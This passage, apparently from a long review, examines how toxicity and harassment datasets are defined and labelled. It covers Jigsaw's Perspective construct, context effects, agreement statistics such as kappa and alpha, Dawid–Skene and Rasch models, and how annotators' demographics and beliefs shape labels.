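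Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers labelled counterspeech as hateful and flagged reclaimed slurs too often. Detoxify's documentation warns that text containing profanity tends to score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

### Harassment as a pattern over messages

Suppose somebody sends "Hi, hope we can talk soon" fifty times to a person who has asked them to stop. Every message is polite, and a toxicity classifier might give each one 0.02. The average is then 0.02 and so is the maximum. Treating the scores as independent chances that a message is toxic gives

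1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 0.64

for the chance that at least one is. This looks more promising, but fifty different customers sending the same sentence to a help desk would also produce 0.64. The calculation leaves out that one person sent all the messages and that the recipient had refused contact.

Harassment can also come from fifty people who each send one mildly unpleasant message, so the pattern is visible only in the recipient's inbox. According to Think with Google, research by Jigsaw and the Economist Intelligence Unit found that people who threaten women online often combine several tactics to push them out of public discourse. Any one message may show little of this combination.

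A codebook for harassment therefore needs a different unit from a codebook for toxicity, such as everything one person sent another in a month or everything one person received in a day. The annotators would also need to know whether the recipient had objected. Perspective grew out of the response to Gamergate, a harassment campaign, but as Rieder and Skop observe, it scores each text alone, although a moderation system could in principle use the structure of a conversation, users' flags and a person's comment history.

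Detecting harassment, though, requires at least some records that a developer concerned about privacy would prefer not to keep. For privacy reasons, Jigsaw advises against making scores part of users' profiles, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that a tool with access to senders, targets and past messages would hold more personal data about everyone involved.

### The criticism of Perspective's construct

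Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that the evidence on this effect is mixed. They cite a 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds caused them to spend less time there. They also cite observational work in which hostility towards the other political side was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and Saveski, Roy and Roy's finding that toxic Twitter conversations have larger and deeper reply trees.

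I don't think this refutes the definition, which only requires that *someone* is likely to leave.

People may scroll for longer without joining any discussion, and a reply tree can grow because two people are fighting after everyone else has left. The studies do count against the idea that toxic comments drive readers away in general. Hartmann and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that the same comment repels some readers and draws in others, so its effect depends on more than the text. The labels can't resolve this, because annotators only guess whether people would leave and never see whether they do.

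Another criticism concerns whether a comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion to count as toxic. Jigsaw's public definition requires both. Rieder and Skop found different wording in the instructions for annotators, and the template in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* is nearly identical to that wording. Slides about Perspective on the website of the conference organiser Data Council give another version for the Civil Comments data.

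| Source of the wording | Link between rudeness and leaving | Who might leave | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's public definition | "that is" | Someone | Likely |
| Annotators' template | "or otherwise" | A user | Somewhat likely |
| Slides on Civil Comments | "that is" | You | Likely |

Hartmann and colleagues read "or otherwise" as a plain "or", which makes rudeness sufficient by itself. On that reading, "lol, dumb take" is toxic by the annotators' definition even if nobody would leave over it, but it isn't toxic by the public definition. "I found out where your mother works" also meets only the annotators' definition, because it could easily silence someone but contains nothing rude. The "or" version is therefore better for studying threats.

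The template is also more ambiguous than the criticism implies. "Rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave" could mean that rudeness is one reason people leave, which would bring it closer to the public definition. The labels don't show how the annotators understood it. If the slides quote the Civil Comments question accurately, the mismatch may not extend to that dataset.

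The complaint about missing detail is harder to answer. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw gives each attribute, such as insult or threat, a single sentence, and doesn't explain how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. Adcock and Collier's standard rules out this lack of detail, which also makes it easier for researchers to use the toxicity score for something else, such as political incivility, where it has done badly.

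### What can be said for it

Nario and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, defend "toxicity" as a term that ordinary annotators easily understand. They say people agreed more readily on which comments might make someone leave a discussion than on which comments fit other terms for problematic content. If so, developers can collect opinions from a wide range of people without training them. This argument is mainly about reliability and depends on Jigsaw's own research, but a construct does need to be applied consistently to be of much use.

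The focus on leaving also gives the construct a purpose. Jigsaw cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back from posting after seeing someone harassed. Harassment is worse than most rudeness, and people may misremember why they stayed silent, but the survey is evidence of the kind of harm Jigsaw had in mind. The studies of time spent on feeds don't measure that harm.

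Jigsaw's technical documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, describes a score as how likely a reader is to *perceive* a comment as toxic. This is a more modest claim than the public definition makes. A user who adopts this interpretation doesn't need to believe that anyone would leave the discussion, but still has to ask which readers it refers to.

Other constructs have the same difficulty with readers. Vargiu and colleagues showed 1,884 Americans profiles of fictional candidates who insulted or ridiculed an opponent, varying the attacker and the circumstances. Insults seemed more uncivil when they came from aggressive candidates and in campaigns where insults were common, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. So perceptions of incivility depend on context too, and even specialists can't easily predict how. Risch likewise argues that the exact meaning of toxicity depends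 on the platform.

Hartmann and colleagues caution that critics, themselves included, had more to find in Jigsaw's tool because Jigsaw published much more about it than its commercial competitors did about theirs.

### When annotators see the conversation

If context matters this much, annotators who see the parent comment should label replies differently. Xenos and colleagues tested this by having new raters label about 10,000 Civil Comments replies with the parent comment in view. For 9,903 of these replies, Yue reports that the new raters called 1.2% toxic, while the original raters, who had seen each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic. But the two groups contained different people, so context may not explain all of the difference.

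*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found an effect in the opposite direction, with annotators in controlled experiments judging a higher proportion of samples toxic when they had context. Both results can be right, because a parent comment may reveal that an apparent insult was banter, or that "I agree completely" endorses something vile. Which happens more often probably depends on how the researchers chose the comments. It would therefore be unwise to assume that labels made without context are always too harsh, or to correct them by a fixed amount.

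Context can also change which comments raters label as toxic. In the original labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. In the labels from raters who saw the parent comment, it was 3.36 times as likely. These raters may have recognised retaliation more accurately, or a nasty parent comment may have biased their view of the reply. The second figure is also rather imprecise, because these raters labelled only about 120 replies as toxic.

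Language models did not respond to context as the raters did, so adding more of a conversation to the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it as a person would. The link between toxic comments and toxic replies was weaker in the labels of every model Yue tested when the model had the parent comment. Even with the parent, Claude Haiku often flagged harmless comments that addressed someone. When both the reply and its parent addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless first-level replies and 50% of those five or more levels down.

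### A codebook for whole threads

Schouten and colleagues designed their dataset to include context, using Reddit threads in six languages about major events, such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Annotators saw the original post, if it had text, and a chain of at least three comments with one highlighted. The codebook covers threats in more detail than a single yes-or-no question could, though the dataset isn't specifically about threats or harassment.

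They first decided whether the comment might be toxic or otherwise negative towards a person or group, and whether it was a counternarrative, meaning a reasoned reply that offers another view. Because these are separate questions, a comment can be both. If both answers were no, the annotator moved on. For comments that needed the full analysis, the scheme covers the following:

- what the comment implies about its subject: a situation, a quality or a behaviour, and whether it is positive or negative
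- the author's attitude, and what the public and experts would think of the claim
- whether the implication concerns the future
- whether the subject is the author, another participant, someone else or a group that includes them

A threat is then the combination of answers in which the author intends a negative future situation for a person or group. Another researcher could require physical harm without inventing a new concept of threat, although someone would have to add that distinction to the labels. The scheme also makes some disagreements between annotators easier to understand. When Schouten and colleagues examined apparent conflicts, they often found defensible alternative readings.

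Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments for testing. GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 training comments, and a smaller model fine-tuned on them kept much of GPT-4o's performance at far lower cost. Performance was better than chance but left much room for improvement. The smaller model learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the codebook, including any mistakes GPT-4o makes about conversations. Each annotator judged a comment within one thread, so even this codebook would miss a person who sends the same polite message in fifty threads.

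## Annotation error, disagreement and how agreement is measured

Two people who label the same comment often disagree, even when both have read the same codebook. Only some of these disagreements come from mistakes, and the labels alone rarely show which.

### Why annotators give different labels

Suppose one annotator marks "Go back where you came from" as toxic and another doesn't. The second annotator may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not specify whether a comment has to name a group to count as toxic. The comment may be ambiguous, because it would be racist if addressed to an immigrant but only unfriendly if addressed to a visitor from a rival football forum. Or the two annotators may interpret it the same way but disagree about how bad it is.

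Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. They argue that the remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause | What may help |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Retrain the annotator, give feedback or remove the annotator's labels |
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite the instructions or change the categories |
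| Ambiguous text | Show more context or drop the text |
| Different values | Say in the instructions which standard to apply, if the project needs a single one |

Managers who misjudge the cause of low agreement can treat annotators unfairly without improving the data. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected them and declined to pay. When agreement is low across a whole project, the instructions or the texts are more likely to be the cause than the annotators, and replacement annotators would have the same trouble.

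They also warn about labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system doing a task meant to record human preferences. This problem might not show up as disagreement, because if several crowd workers secretly paste the comments they are labelling into the same chatbot, their labels may agree unusually well.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" for plausible differences, because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. But some variation is error. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs and explained their answers. They then checked their own answers and each other's. The number of pairs with more than one accepted label fell after the self-check and fell again after the peer check. The self-check is good evidence of error, since annotators were rejecting their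 own answers. The peer check is harder to interpret because a colleague may reject an unusual but defensible reading.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts that get the same label from both annotators. It looks too good when most texts are harmless. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 comments as toxic and give the same label to 90:

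| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If both had picked their 10 comments at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

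The low figure makes sense, because B flagged only half of the comments that A flagged. If each annotator had marked 50 comments as toxic and 90 labels still matched, the expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa from a dataset with few toxic comments isn't directly comparable with one from a dataset that is half toxic.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when each annotator has labelled only some of the texts, which is normal in crowdsourcing. Alpha compares disagreements:

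alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from all 200 differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is therefore 0.45, nearly the same as kappa. On a five-step scale, alpha can also give more weight to a disagreement between "not toxic" and "extremely toxic" than to one between neighbouring steps.

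*Something Just Like TRuST* reports an alpha of 0.56 for its own toxicity labels and lists earlier values of 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 0.64 for ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. The datasets differ in their texts, categories and shares of toxic content, so these values can't be used to rank the four teams' work. Most of ToxiGen's labels came from the prompts used to generate its texts, so its alpha is little evidence of their quality. *Something Just Like TRuST* found these prompt-derived labels particularly noisy.

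There is no accepted statistic for measuring agreement, and no accepted cut-off for a good value. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent. Several of the researchers they interviewed aimed for high agreement mainly because outsiders expect it, although they knew it doesn't prove the labels correct.

### Why agreement doesn't settle validity

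Two annotators who flag every comment containing "stupid" and nothing else would have a kappa of 1. They would both flag the student's complaint about a stupid essay and miss "I'll be waiting by your car tonight". Annotators can also agree because they share an assumption or misread an instruction in the same way.

High agreement may not carry over to another set of annotators. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people who spoke German and English to label 96 texts for hate speech. The source dataset's two original annotators had reported almost perfect agreement, but the new annotators' majority vote matched the original labels on only 72% of the texts (kappa 0.44). Translation explains some of this, because the new annotators saw half of the texts in German, but kappa was only 0.48 for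 the English ones.

Careful annotators will disagree if they have different values or have to guess at missing context, so low agreement doesn't show that they worked badly. Agreement also depends on which texts are chosen. With the same annotators, a researcher who picks borderline comments will get a lower figure than one who mixes obviously abusive texts with clearly harmless ones.

### Test questions and attention checks

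Project managers therefore need a way to check annotators' work other than comparing annotators with each other. A common method is to mix in test questions, which are texts whose label the manager already knows. An attention check is a test question so easy that anyone who reads it should pass.

Abercrombie and colleagues used eight clear-cut examples as attention checks. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds of the study, 22 got all eight right, and the results include only those 22. Agreement would have been similar with the other six included. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, excluded nine workers who failed an attention check in a study of hate speech against women. Among the remaining workers, alpha was still only 0.15 for a yes-or-no label. Most of the disagreement in these studies apparently had causes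 other than inattention.

Difficult test questions detect more unreliable annotators, but they can also remove people for their opinions. If the manager's "correct" answer to a borderline joke is "toxic", annotators who find the joke harmless are removed, and agreement among those who remain goes up. The dataset may then look better only because it reflects fewer points of view. Test questions should therefore have answers that follow clearly from the written instructions. They should also cover the full range of texts, because annotators who recognise obvious insults may still miss veiled threats.

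### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely repeat items to test whether an annotator gives the same answer to the same text on another day. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

In the bilingual hate-speech study, people repeated the task after at least two weeks and gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.49. The least consistent person matched their earlier answers on 20% of the texts. Guessing would give about 50% agreement if the answers were evenly split, so this person may have mixed up the two options in one round, despite passing every attention check.

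This inconsistency limits how well different people can agree. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each text and gives it with probability r. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.745, so r = 0.85

and people depart from their usual answer 15% of the time. Two annotators with identical views would also agree on only 74.5% of the texts. The actual agreement between annotators was 64.2%. To produce that figure, a pair would need to have different usual answers on about 21% of the texts, well below the 36% on which their labels differed. This calculation is rough, since people surely waver more on some texts than on others, but it suggests that a good deal of what looks like a clash of opinions is people being inconsistent.

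Repeats can measure how stable the labels are, but so far they can't reliably explain why a particular text divides people. *Consistency is Key* proposes that a text divides people by their values if annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and that the text is ambiguous or difficult if they don't stick to them either. The idea is sensible, but the test didn't support it. Sixteen annotators labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, twice, and again about a quarter of the answers changed. Two postdoctoral researchers then classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their categories didn't predict the two kinds of agreement, and the researchers hardly agreed on the categories themselves, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language. The experiment was small and used texts chosen for high disagreement, so a larger one might do better.

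### Training, experts and the number of annotators

Training helps most when the instructions are unclear, because annotators' questions reveal what the codebook leaves out. But it doesn't guarantee high agreement. The six students who labelled *Something Just Like TRuST* went through three rounds of training and reached an alpha of 0.56, within the range of the earlier datasets. Training can also raise agreement by leading annotators to repeat the trainer's mistakes.

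Researchers often check crowd labels against expert labels. In the study of hate speech against women, two of the researchers labelled the tweets and a legal expert settled their disagreements. Crowd workers matched these labels about 64% of the time when deciding whether a tweet was hate speech. The experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hate speech, so a worker who never flagged anything would also have matched them 64% of the time. For the four tweets that the experts labelled as threats or violent abuse, only 9 of the 38 crowd labels were in that category. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that threat labels from crowd workers may be unreliable.

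Experts can be far more consistent than crowd workers. *Temporal and Second Language Influence* cites a project on abusive language in which experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for the crowd. But the experts worked on other texts and under closer supervision, and consistent labels can still be wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues decline to treat their expert labels as the truth. Experts are most useful when a task needs knowledge the crowd lacks, such as the meaning of an obscure slur, but they have no special authority on what ordinary readers find insulting.

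How many annotators each text needs depends on the purpose. If annotators independently make careless mistakes 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of texts and a majority of five on 0.9%. In the bilingual study, the majority vote stayed the same in the second round for 88.4% of texts, which made it clearly more consistent than individual answers.

Estimating the share of people who object to a text takes many more annotators. If the public is evenly split, an estimate from five annotators has a standard error of 0.22, and 25 annotators reduce it to 0.10. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) lists four datasets that keep individual ratings, with averages of 4.0, 4.7, 8.7 and 31.7 annotators per text after cleaning. Only the last could give a reasonably precise share for a single comment, though the others can still show patterns across thousands of comments.

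### Screen layout and question order

Small features of the task affect the labels too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task. Every group labelled the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions, and three people in each group labelled each tweet.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
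| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labeled as hate speech is a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which produced the lowest shares, is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, each category got fewer positive answers in the second pass, perhaps from fatigue.

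Question order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The share of offensive language barely changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. The order of the texts can matter too. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites Beck and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that order effects and fatigue change people's answers over a session. Giving each annotator the texts in a different random order won't remove such effects, but it stops them from always affecting the same comments.

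Kern and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT models on the labels from each layout and tested them on the labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on offensive and non-offensive tweets) was 0.77 for the model trained on single-screen labels and between 0.79 and 0.80 for the rest. For hate speech it ranged from 0.68 to 0.70. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout, which suggests that they had learned little that was specific to it. Layout therefore matters more for estimating how common hate speech is than for comparing model architectures. A study comparing two years of data could easily find a false trend if the labelling task was designed differently each year.

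### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

An important decision is whether annotators should give their own opinion or apply somebody else's standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call these the descriptive and prescriptive paradigms in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Descriptive annotation is a kind of survey, so disagreement between annotators is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap.

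They tested the contrast with 60 people, randomly divided into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 tweets.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

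The bottom row is the most useful for judging existing datasets. People given a short definition were no more consistent than people asked for their opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Jigsaw's annotators also worked from a brief definition of toxicity, and the Civil Comments version refers to what would make "you" leave a discussion. Their labels therefore probably reflect personal opinion more than the application of a rule, whatever Jigsaw intended.

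Annotators may also guess differently about what the researcher wants. One worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues thought requesters weren't looking for opinions, while another regarded personal experience as "part of what you're paying for". If both label the same dataset, the share of positive labels measures neither public opinion nor compliance with a rule. Röttger and colleagues think much of the field's data has this problem.

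A platform enforcing a written policy needs the rule-based approach, while a researcher studying how people perceive insults needs the other. The kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same standard, but not that the standard is good. Guidelines that omitted veiled threats could produce equally high agreement.

### Dawid and Skene's model of annotator error

Majority voting counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. It assumes that every text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has fixed true-positive and false-positive rates.

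Suppose 20% of comments are toxic. Anna flags 90% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones, while Ben and Cara each flag 60% and 30%. Anna flags a comment and the other two don't. The probabilities of this combination are

- toxic: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.029
- not toxic: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.020

so the comment is toxic with probability 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.020), or about 0.6. A majority vote would have called it harmless.

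Nobody knows the annotators' rates in advance. A program can start from the majority votes, estimate each annotator's rates as if those votes were true, use the rates to recalculate each text's probability, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This needs many labels from each annotator, because someone who has seen only two toxic comments gives almost no information about their true-positive rate. Xu and Jurgens report that models which pull individual estimates towards the group average work best when annotators have few labels.

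A probability calculated from annotators' votes depends mostly on the assumption that each comment has one true label, and it can be badly wrong when that assumption is false. For example, if annotators are each right 80% of the time and toxic and harmless comments are equally common, the odds that a comment flagged by six out of ten is toxic are 4⁶ / 4⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If 60 out of 100 flag it, the odds are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. That would be reasonable if the annotators were trying to establish a fact and making independent mistakes. But if 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, the estimate should stay at 0.6 however many people the researcher asks.

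So the model suits rule-based labels, because the rule usually implies a correct answer. Even then, annotators must make their mistakes independently. If six people miss the same sarcasm because nobody showed them the parent comment, the model counts their shared mistake as six separate pieces of evidence.

### Rasch scaling and the severity of annotators

For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, let annotators differ in strictness and tried to remove the effect of that difference from the comments' scores. The method comes from educational testing. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives the basic formula, in which the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the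 question's difficulty.

For hate speech, the comment takes the place of the person, and the annotator adds a third term. For a yes-or-no question,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ − α

where P is the chance of the answer "yes", θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the difficulty of the question and α is the annotator's severity. Questions with more than two answers have a further term for each step up the scale. "Severity" has the same sense as in marking exams, so a severe annotator is *slower* to give a high hatefulness rating.

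The estimated difficulty of the question "Is this hate speech?" was 0.86. For a comment with a hatefulness of 1.5, the formula gives:

| Annotator's severity | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.41 |

Two of these annotators could easily disagree without either being careless. The model accounts for such disagreement but requires each annotator to be reasonably consistent.

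The model can separate an annotator's severity from the mildness of the comments only if annotators rate some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each of about 10,000 workers 20 new comments and 6 reference comments. Each new comment got four ratings. Each reference comment got between 500 and 1,200, which helped to link all the workers into one network. Ten questions covered matters from disrespect to genocide, and their estimated difficulties were in a sensible order, with negative sentiment the easiest to find and genocide the hardest. The scale was less successful at separating some of the intended levels of hatefulness, such as hostility and dehumanisation.

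The reported reliability of the comment scores was high, at 0.94, but Kennedy and colleagues had deliberately chosen comments from across the whole range. Reliability here measures how large the real differences between comments are relative to measurement error, so it would probably be lower for ordinary comments, most of which are harmless and close together on the scale.

The correction also can't remove a bias that all the annotators share. Adding the same number to every θ and every α leaves θ − α unchanged, so the ratings show only how severe annotators are relative to one another. If the whole pool underrates a certain kind of insult, comments containing it will get scores that are too low.

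The most doubtful assumption is that an annotator is equally severe about every comment. Someone might have a severity of −1 for insults to one group and 1 for insults to another. If that person rated equal numbers of both, the model would estimate a severity of about 0 and correct nothing, although the table shows how much their answers would differ between two equally hateful comments. Maurer and colleagues find that the effect of an annotator's characteristics often depends on the wording of the text, which is hard to reconcile with a single severity per person. A researcher could estimate severity separately for each target group, but 26 comments per worker are too few to do this for individuals, so the researcher would have to pool workers who are expected to judge alike.

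## Whether annotators' demographics change their labels

Correcting for severity group by group would work if people of the same race, age or country judged alike, and to some extent they do. Most large studies find differences between demographic groups, but the differences are usually small, and which groups are stricter varies from study to study. Annotators' beliefs and the kind of text they are reading often affect labels more than demographics do.

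### Identity and experience of abuse

In the largest American study, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 20 comments each. They counted an answer as "toxic" if it was "moderately toxic" or higher. They estimated how much each trait changes the odds of that answer while holding the other traits constant. The right-hand column converts the odds into percentages for a comment that 30% of the comparison group would call toxic.

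| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Chance of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
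| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Annotators who had been targets of abuse were stricter, perhaps out of empathy, while those who had seen abuse online were more lenient, perhaps because they had got used to it. Annotators reported these experiences after the rating task, so someone who had just rated a dozen comments as toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target.

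The ratio of 1.64 holds other traits constant, so it compares LGBTQ+ annotators with others who have the same experience of abuse. Because LGBTQ+ people report far more harassment than others, the overall difference between the two groups is probably larger.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) used a much smaller sample, but it matched the US population in sex, age and race. The 262 participants each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. For the same comments, Black participants' ratings were 0.29 points higher than white participants' and 0.59 points higher than those of Hispanic participants, who gave the lowest ratings of any racial group. Kumar and colleagues put all minorities in one category, which may have averaged a strict group with a lenient one.

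The two studies conflict on age. In Pei and Jurgens's data, people aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Kumar and colleagues found that people aged 35 to 44 were less strict than the youngest adults and did not differ significantly from older people.

### Beliefs and the kind of text

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) looks at beliefs as well as identity. In its main study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five that were vulgar but insulted nobody, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". They then answered questions about their beliefs. The table gives the correlations between beliefs and average offensiveness ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

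| Annotator's belief or leaning | Anti-Black posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Race made less difference than most of these beliefs. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59. This gap is 0.30 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would be stricter than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English didn't differ significantly, although the researchers had expected white annotators to rate these posts as more toxic.

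A second study used more posts (571) and fewer annotators (173), with six ratings per post. In this study, conservative annotators did rate posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the association was weak.

The strong correlations in the main study need careful interpretation. A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in people's average rating of five posts. They would account for less of the variation in single ratings, because averages are steadier. Some of the beliefs also overlap with the judgement being measured. People who think hate speech does little harm unsurprisingly find hateful posts less offensive, and this correlation doesn't explain where either opinion comes from.

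As the opposite signs in the table show, conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. These differences could cancel out in a dataset that mixes both kinds of post, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no difference between conservatives and liberals on a random comment.

### Members of the targeted group

If group differences depend on the text, they might be largest for texts about the annotators' own group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* tested this with three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 Civil Comments. A third of the comments were sampled from those mentioning African Americans and another third from those mentioning LGBTQ people. The table shows each pool's odds of applying a label, relative to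 the control pool.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. The difference for threats is larger, but threats are so rare that it changes few labels. If the control pool labeled 1% of comments as threats, the African American pool would label 1.4% as threats. That would hardly affect a moderator's work, but it would raise a researcher's estimate of how common threats are by two-fifths.

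Averages close to 1 can hide disagreement about individual comments. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from one of the two identity pools differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, about equally often in each direction. But two panels of five people from the same pool would also differ this much on some comments, so 12% overstates the effect of identity.

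Recruitment may also have reduced the differences. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, saw explanations when they got one wrong and needed at least 75% correct. The recruiting company then chose those with the highest scores. The screening left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it still selected people who agreed with the researchers about toxicity in general.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, matched annotators to texts more closely. They took 2,520 machine-written posts from ToxiGen about eight groups and had a language model write surrounding conversations for many of them, which gave 6,822 items. They used 828 annotators in the United States and collected six ratings per item, three from members of the group discussed and three from other people. Group members and the other annotators disagreed on whether an item was toxic 27.5%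 of the time.

Whether outsiders were more lenient than group members depended on the group discussed. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly balanced. Adding a conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people and increased it for the other groups.

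Kumar and colleagues found LGBTQ+ annotators stricter than other people. Suvarna and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, perhaps because the two studies asked different questions. Kumar and colleagues asked for people's own ratings of random comments, while Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the group it was about*. Annotators outside that group have to guess how its members would react, and may prefer to overestimate the toxicity.

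Chance also explains some of the 27.5%. Suppose that 25% of people in every group would call a post toxic. The majority of a three-person panel would call it toxic 16% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 26% of the time. This comparison is rough because Suvarna and colleagues used a cut-off on a five-point scale instead of a majority vote. The consistent direction for some groups is better evidence of a real difference than the overall figure.

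### Differences between countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 35 comments from Jigsaw's datasets and five obviously harmless ones, and the researchers removed anyone who got a harmless one wrong. Every comment got ratings from at least three people in each region. Half of the comments were likely to divide people because their original toxicity labels averaged around 0.5, so the differences in ratings are probably larger than they would be for ordinary comments.

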